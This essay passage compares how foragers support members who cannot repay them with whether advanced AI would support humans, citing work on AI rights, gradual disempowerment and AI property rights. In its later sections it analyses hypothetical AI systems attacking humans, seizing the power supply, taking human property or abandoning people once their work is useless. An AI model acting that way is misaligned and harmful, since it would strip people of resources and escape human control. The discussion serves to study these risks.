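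Compassion should therefore reach people whom no bargain would cover, especially when their helplessness is obvious. But Sznycer and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to act compassionately towards those who had little value as partners, and compassion did not always lead them to help members of other groups. In their own three experiments, volunteers could give up money to help a stranger, who was in fact simulated by a computer. Volunteers gave more to strangers who were in need and to those willing to make sacrifices for them. In some cases, need no longer mattered once volunteers knew how willing the stranger was to make such sacrifices.

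Sznycer and colleagues interpret this as a search for long-term partners. They also predicted that people would more readily forgive an ungenerous stranger who was in need than one who was well off, since a needy person may be unable to give. People who reason this way might not blame a disabled man for never bringing meat.

Parental feeling doesn't automatically extend to disabled adults. Japanese macaques look after their infants, but Kessler cites a study of a population in which many animals were born with malformed limbs and the others gave disabled members no special care. Burkart and colleagues note that human and marmoset mothers tend to adjust their care to how much help they expect. Depending on helpers may have made people kind to other people's babies, but it may also have made mothers readier to give up a baby when help was scarce. A disabled newborn is helpless and so should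 arouse compassion, yet people in many societies considered a baby's disability an acceptable reason to kill it.

### Nursing the sick without spreading disease

Caring for a sick person can infect the carer and then the whole camp, so we might expect natural selection to make people keep away. Kessler hypothesises that humans overcame this problem through two kinds of behaviour with separate origins. One is care for a particular patient, which would have grown out of care for offspring. The other is behaviour that protects the community, such as removing waste, burying the dead and keeping shelters clean.

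Nursing the sick would have helped infections spread, making cleaner habits more valuable. Those habits would have made nursing less dangerous, so people could do more of it. Kessler thinks this cycle helped produce today's large human healthcare networks.

People with injuries and lifelong disabilities may have benefited from the same process. Early humans probably couldn't always tell infectious illnesses from other kinds, so they may have responded to both similarly. Caring for someone with a broken leg carries little risk of infection, which lowers the average danger of caregiving.

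But protecting the community can mean harming the patient. Termites eat nest-mates infected with a fungus, and in colonies of fungus-growing ants, other ants drive back workers that handle waste if they try to return to the rest of the nest. By the same logic, a human group might isolate a sick person or leave them behind.

The evidence consists mainly of comparisons between species, and many of the observations come from the most studied animals. Researchers can't yet tell from fossils when either behaviour became common in humans. The hypothesis is also better at explaining why people risk nursing someone through a fever than why they would spend thirty years feeding a healthy man who can't walk.

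### How little the food costs

Some support may need little explanation because each giver loses so little. Suppose a camp of thirty includes one frail woman who eats 1,800 calories a day and produces nothing. If the other 29 feed her in equal shares, each gives up 62 calories a day, about a mouthful of meat. With five such people in the camp, each of the other 25 would give up 360 calories, which is much harder to overlook. On the day after a big kill, giving up even 360 calories might be no sacrifice, because the meat would soon spoil.

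Aktipis rewrites Hamilton's rule to account for differences in need. Selection favours helping if s > 1/d, where s is the giver's stake in the recipient's welfare and d is how many times more the recipient needs the food than the giver does. If a starving woman needs a meal twenty times as much as a hunter who has plenty, a stake of just over 0.05 is enough, which is less than the average relatedness between adults in an Agta camp.

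However, people won't necessarily help just because helping would require little of them. Suppose ten people each have 2 units of food and care a tenth as much about the meals of a disabled neighbour, who has no food, as about their own. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, one of the ten acting alone would give him 0.18 units. All ten together would give him only 0.20, because once he had that much, each would rather leave the rest to the others. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* describes the same temptation to let others help the people we value.

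The result is very different if the ten agree to give equal amounts. They would then all prefer to give 0.18 units each, so the disabled man gets 1.8 units, exactly as much as each of them has left. A scolding as unpleasant as losing 8 percent of one period's food would be enough to stop anyone from breaking the agreement, because they would gain so little by doing so.

This is an illustration, not a published result, but it suggests how the explanations could work together. None of the ten expects anything back, and none cares very much about the disabled man. With a rule, their mild concern is enough to get him a full share of food, and it gives them a reason to choose that rule over the many others that punishment could enforce. It doesn't matter whether they care because of kinship, friendship or compassion. But if nobody in the camp cares about someone at all, as may be true of an outsider,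 nobody would want such a rule for that person.

Food is also the easiest kind of help to divide. Thirty people can each give up a mouthful to feed a frail woman, but someone has to carry her to the next camp, wash her or stay behind with her. Most of this work probably falls to her family, so a camp could be generous with meat and still abandon a person with no close relatives when it moved.

### Whom each explanation reaches

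The table applies these explanations to four people who produce no food. The frail parent has adult children in camp, the disabled adult has no relatives there, and the outsider belongs to another people. The child's parents are alive, and neighbours who depend on them may help feed the child so that the family stays in camp.

| Explanation | Frail parent | Unrelated disabled adult | Child disabled from birth | Outsider |
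|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Yes, though the care may leave no extra descendants | No | Yes, from family, with the same limit | No |
| Interdependence | While others would miss her childcare, advice or company | If others would miss what he does | Mainly through people's stake in the parents | Rarely |
| Reputation | Mostly by making neglect look bad | If onlookers admire the carer | If onlookers admire the parents or helpers | Only if the carer's own group approves |
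| Enforced norms | If the rule includes her | If the rule includes him | If the rule includes the child, though some rules allow killing at birth | Seldom, since rules for outsiders often require an exchange |
| Compassion | Yes | Yes, but probably less than for family | Yes, but not reliably at birth | Sometimes, but often more weakly |
| Healthcare networks | When she is ill, mostly from family | When he is ill, if someone will nurse him | When the child is ill, mostly from family | Least likely, especially if people fear infection |
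| Low cost | Food in good times, and carrying if her children can manage it | Food in good times, but seldom carrying | Food in good times, and carrying while the child is small | Food when there is plenty, if anyone cares at all |

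## Would insurance protect humans who could not repay advanced AI?

One hopeful argument is that powerful AI systems would protect humans out of self-interest, as strong foragers support weak ones. This argument is harder to make for a possible future in which AI systems do every job better and more cheaply than people, so that human work adds nothing they need. Humans would then be more like a hunter whose leg will never heal than one with a fever, who can repay help once he recovers.

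That future has not arrived. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that people own all the computers that run AI systems and are still far better than machines at most jobs that involve handling awkward physical objects, such as folding laundry. AI developers therefore still need people for physical work, though Salib and Goldstein don't expect people to keep this advantage for very long.

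### Trade while people are useful

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that trade could keep the peace as long as humans have something to offer. In their model, humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 units and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

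One proposed remedy is to give AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Humans could then trade with an AI, for example by selling it computing time in return for a vaccine. If each side gains 3 units per trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more from peace than it would have from a surprise attack.

This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but this holds only if the discount is small. If each trade counts 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 units today, and attacking yields more. To break even with one trade a day, each side would have to value next year at about 80 percent of this year. The payoffs are invented, so these figures can't be used to predict what real AI systems would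 do, but they show that the participation constraint on two hunters applies here too.

A more serious problem is that cooperation through trade, like sharing between two hunters, depends on neither side knowing when it will end. If AI systems can foresee when human work will become worthless to them, they have a reason to stop cooperating before then.

Salib and Goldstein think people could still be able to repay AI for a long time, even if it becomes better than them at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers. But if it were short of energy, people would be using energy it needed, and it would do better to seize the power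 supply and let people "starve in the dark".

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) objects that economists who use this argument forget that AI can be copied. A lawyer can't do two things at once, but an AI could start another copy of itself, so a person's work would be worth no more than the cost of running the copy, which might be a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that wage, employing a human might not be worth the trouble. The essay points out that people with severe mental disabilities who cannot read are already unemployable in a modern economy.

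Salib and Goldstein had accounted for copies of AI systems, which also need chips. The disagreement is therefore about how much computing power a person's work would save. The economist Restrepo (2025) expects wages to settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace human work, while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. People might still earn something, but AI systems would lose little if people stopped working.

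### Institutions that stop needing people

Humans could also lose their protection without any AI system attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Workers have received about 60 percent of the United States' national income for over a century. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

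Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even as the overall economy booms.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this with countries whose rulers neglect their citizens because their money comes from natural resources instead of taxes on people's work. Drago and Laine believe people can still prevent this outcome. Among other measures, they want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and ordinary people to control their own AI systems. These measures would work by keeping humans out of chronic need, so that nobody had to rely on the generosity of AI systems or their owners.

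These arguments about interdependence explain how powerful institutions could lose their self-interested reasons to support ordinary people, but they don't prove that support would then end. The !Kung fed relatives who had become senile, and many governments today support people who will never work. But the people who make those decisions have parents and children, and may become disabled themselves.

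The reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens, but argues that there is little reason to expect the leaders of the strongest countries and AI companies to lose power too, unless their AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. If those leaders kept power, most people would depend on a few powerful humans rather than on AI systems. The rulers would have relatives and friends among the people who needed support, and could fall from power and need it themselves, so kinship and insurance could both still give them some reason to provide it.

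In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. People who resisted while their work was still needed would have bargaining power and might win promises of support.

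Humans would then have to worry about whether a stronger AI would keep its promises. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans and AI systems can't simply sign a treaty not to destroy each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Foragers face the same problem of limited commitment, but they can respond to a broken promise by withholding meat later, which the victim of a successful attack could not do.

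### No recovery and no shared risk

Insurance can still cover people who have nothing to trade and no bargaining power if they may recover, or if the givers could suffer the same misfortune. Neither condition would seem to hold between humans and advanced AI, because the humans would not regain the ability to repay and the AI would not risk ending up in their position.

If AI systems keep improving, people who have fallen behind are unlikely to catch up. The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) considers one way they might. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, asks why people couldn't be upgraded if AI systems can be, perhaps after their brains have been digitally copied. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that brains didn't evolve to be easy to update, whereas engineers can design AI systems that are. Even if upgrades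 were possible, somebody would have to pay for them. A self-interested AI would do so only if it gained more from improving a human than from spending the same amount on another AI.

An AI system could not become a human, but it could easily become a weaker or outdated AI, so AI systems have a reason to insure one another. The best system in the world this year may soon be obsolete, and it might gladly support older systems now if newer ones would support it later.

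Humans would benefit only if the agreement included them. Suppose each capable AI gives up one unit of resources per period to keep outdated AIs running, and could give up a second unit to support humans. The first contribution gives the AI protection it may one day need. The second would bring it no benefit unless abandoning humans would make it doubt that other AIs would keep their promise to it. AI systems also wouldn't need a rule covering everyone to avoid disputes over who qualified, because humans would usually be easy to tell apart from AI systems.

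The help that outdated AIs need might also be of little use to people. Newer AIs could store an outdated one on a disk and switch it on again later, whereas a person has to eat every day.

### Would AI systems leave people's savings alone?

Humans who could not repay advanced AI might live on what they own, as some retired people do. Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares a future full of superior robots to a foreign country where one plans to retire. A retired person cares less about whether the locals value her skills than about whether they will rob her. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, what humans own should buy them a comfortable life in a very rich world.

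A person who lives on rent or profits isn't receiving a subsidy. Humans who lived this way would be more like old farmers who control land than like old foragers with few possessions. People who owned nothing would still need someone to support them.

Property rights also give people little protection if the strongest party ignores them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero. The paper then assumes this does not happen and compares ways of sharing out wealth.

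Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why advanced AI might not take humans' property. Everything in Alaska apart from federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next and stop working and investing. Similarly, if AI systems owned property, taking everything from humans would make the AI systems' own property less safe.

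In the interview, Assadi imagines weak, medium and strong AIs that work together. If the strong ones robbed humans because humans were useless, the weak ones would expect the same treatment when they became obsolete. Even an AI that would never become obsolete might refrain from robbing humans, because frightened weaker AIs could refuse to work for it or demand higher pay.

Filan objects that Americans in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, while a productive AI is not in the same position as an unproductive human. AI systems could decide to protect only those who do useful work. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will eventually stop being useful, so this rule would exclude them as well.

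This is a good answer if AI systems would divide the world into the useful and the useless. It is much weaker if they would divide it into AIs and humans, because no AI would have to fear being reclassified as a human. Assadi doubts that AIs would choose this second division, since most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and he thinks humans and AIs will probably have worked in mixed organisations for a long time. But people have sustained such a lopsided division before, when slaveholders in North America denied property to enslaved Black people for generations while white people's property remained fairly secure.

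Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everybody else, or if AI systems can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights. He also discusses the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a powerful society suddenly met a much weaker one, shared no laws with it, and took everything. He thinks humans would be safer if AI systems joined the existing economy gradually and came to rely on its laws.

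### Kinship, reputation and compassion

Most of the other reasons foragers have for supporting people who can't repay them also look weak for AI systems. AI systems are not our genetic relatives, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect their help. Interdependence would protect people only while AI systems needed their work, property or company. Salib and Goldstein suggest it might last longer if systems trained on human writing came to prefer that humans do certain jobs, even when machines do them better, but they call this idea speculative.

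Caring for humans could improve an AI's reputation if other powerful agents were watching, cared about how it treated the weak, and could choose whether to work with it. A single dominant AI would have no such agents to impress. Reputation would also matter less if AI systems could judge one another by inspecting them directly. Filan points out that it is much easier to examine an AI's training data and artificial neurons than a person's brain, though Assadi argues that these systems are still too opaque for inspection to remove the need for trust.

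Developers would have to train compassion into AI systems, and that compassion would have to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested something like this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained a small language model on about 3,000 computer-written documents that associated concern for animals with good results. The model then scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers about animals.

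In a separate comparison, training a model on documents about animals also made its answers more compassionate towards humans, although the documents never mentioned humans. This improvement survived some further training. On the animal test, the model trained on documents at first scored higher than the one trained on questions and answers, but after 5,000 examples of unrelated training, both scored about 52 percent.

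The result is mildly encouraging because concern for one kind of vulnerable creature extended to another. But the tests measured only a small model's written answers to questions, so they fall far short of showing that a powerful AI would support people even if doing so left it worse off.

### Ways in which AI systems are not like hunters

Designers can try to make AI systems care about humans directly, rather than relying on self-interest to produce the same behaviour, as it might among people who evolved in small camps where each member could need the others' help. Filan suggests that if this worked reliably, there would be little need to protect people through property rights. Assadi replies that the values of AI systems could drift as later generations replace the first, and he would like property rights to protect people if that happens.

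Foragers can also put pressure on their best hunters, which humans might be unable to do to advanced AI. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of bands that ridiculed and shunned skilled hunters who wouldn't share, and occasionally ambushed and killed them. Even the best hunter is not much stronger than his neighbours and has to sleep near them. AI systems more powerful than all of humanity would be much less vulnerable to the people they refused to help.

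On the other hand, supporting humans could take a far smaller share of an AI economy's output than feeding one disabled adult takes of a camp's food. Suppose AI systems produced a thousand times as much as the world does now. They could give humanity as much as it produces today with 0.1 percent of their output. AI systems that valued resources on the logarithmic scale used for the hunters would choose to give about that much even if they cared only a thousandth as much about humans' consumption as about their own.

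That calculation assumes that AI systems, like hunters with plenty of meat, benefit less from each extra unit as they get richer. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it could always use more energy and computer chips, and would never have a surplus like the hunters' leftover meat. If it also cared nothing for humans, it would have no reason of its own to give them even 0.1 percent.
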